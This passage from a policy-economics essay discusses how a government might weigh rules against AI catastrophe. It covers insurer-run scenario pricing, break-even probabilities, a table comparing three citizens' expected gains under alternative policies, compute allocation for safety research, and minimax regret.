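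The objection matters less for policy than it first appears. Even if nobody can justify a probability of 10%, the right number isn't necessarily zero, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were below the break-even level. The objection is strongest against a precise result, such as a finding that the country should spend exactly 15.8% of GDP on safety.

A harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs, so the main unknown is how often the drug will cause it. With advanced AI, some of the most important disasters may be ones that nobody has imagined, and an analyst can't assign probabilities to those.

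Their remedy is to have one group invent detailed disasters and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The groups would repeat the exercise, adding to the list of imagined disasters over time. Keeping the groups separate means the people who invent a frightening story don't also decide how plausible it is.

The US government already does part of this for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. One scenario specified the Atlanta street corner where a radioactive car bomb would explode, the quantity of caesium and the wind direction. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must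 take part, and the wider terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

The estimated losses from one hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. An analyst can use such a figure without knowing how likely the attack is. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent the attack completely, it breaks even when the chance of the attack is about 0.4% a year.

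The example also shows that the terrorism exercise is limited, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost if it happened but not how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* would have underwriters estimate the probability as well, but EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents to fill this gap, and notes that cyberattack insurance took about 20 years to mature.

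Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit reply that in autumn 2001 most people thought terrorism uninsurable too, and that many AI disasters would do familiar kinds of damage. This argument is persuasive for a cyberattack or a financial crash. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe covers many events that underwriters could price, but they would have much less basis for pricing extinction.

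### Reporting results without choosing a view

An analyst can still help a legislature without deciding who is right about AI, most simply by publishing the result for each combination of probability and discount rate, along with the break-even probabilities. The analyst should also vary the rule's effectiveness. If the rule in the running example removed only a tenth of the danger at the same cost, its break-even probability at a 1% discount rate would rise from 2.2% to 22%.

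It also helps to look for policies that people would support despite their differences. One alternative to the full rule is a small safety measure that costs 0.03 units and removes a tenth of the danger. Another is to spend two years testing AI systems and adopt the full rule only if a warning sign appears. Suppose that the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and an 8% chance if it isn't, that the tests are free, and that the rule would still work after two years. The table shows how much each citizen expects to gain or lose, compared with doing nothing.

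| Citizen | Full rule now | Small measure | Rule only after a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (10%, 1%) | +7.05 | +0.87 | +6.94 |
| Ben (10%, 5%) | −0.79 | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| Chen (0.5%, 1%) | −1.55 | +0.02 | +0.20 |

Ben and Chen reject the full rule, but all three citizens prefer either alternative to doing nothing. Ana would rather have the rule at once, though waiting leaves her only about 0.1 units worse off. Waiting carries a one in five chance of missing a catastrophe if one is coming, but it avoids most of the cost if there is no danger.

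An agency could still miss this agreement. If it combined Chen's probability with Ben's discount rate, it would find that both alternatives cost more than they are worth, even though no citizen holds both views. The analyst should therefore report some results for the combinations of probability and discount rate that people actually hold.

Waiting is much less attractive if the evidence is weak. If the warning sign had a 40% chance of appearing even when there was no danger, Chen would reject the conditional rule. The best test question in the study of sceptics and concerned experts would have narrowed their disagreement only slightly, so a sign as informative as the one in the example may be hard to find. A government also can't wait if the danger might arrive during the tests, or if companies would use the time to build systems that no later rule could control.

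Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether computing power for extra safety research should come from a company's customers or from its work on stronger models. The answer depends mainly on what share of the company's computing power customers could use once that work was finished. In the baseline case, taking computing power from customers is cheaper if that share is above 63.5%. The threshold is the same whether the assumed risk at full speed is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from, even if they disagree about how much to use.

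When no policy suits everyone, a government can choose the one it would regret least. Under this approach, called *minimax regret*, it measures how far each policy falls short of the best one for each view, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the only choices are to adopt the full rule or do nothing, the government would adopt the rule, because adopting it falls short by 1.55 units if Chen is right, while doing nothing falls short by 7.05 units if Ana is right.

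If it considered only Ben's and Chen's views, it would do nothing, because both reject the rule. Adding one very worried and patient person to the list can therefore reverse the decision, however few people share that person's views. An analyst who uses this method should say who is on the list and show what happens when the most extreme views are removed.
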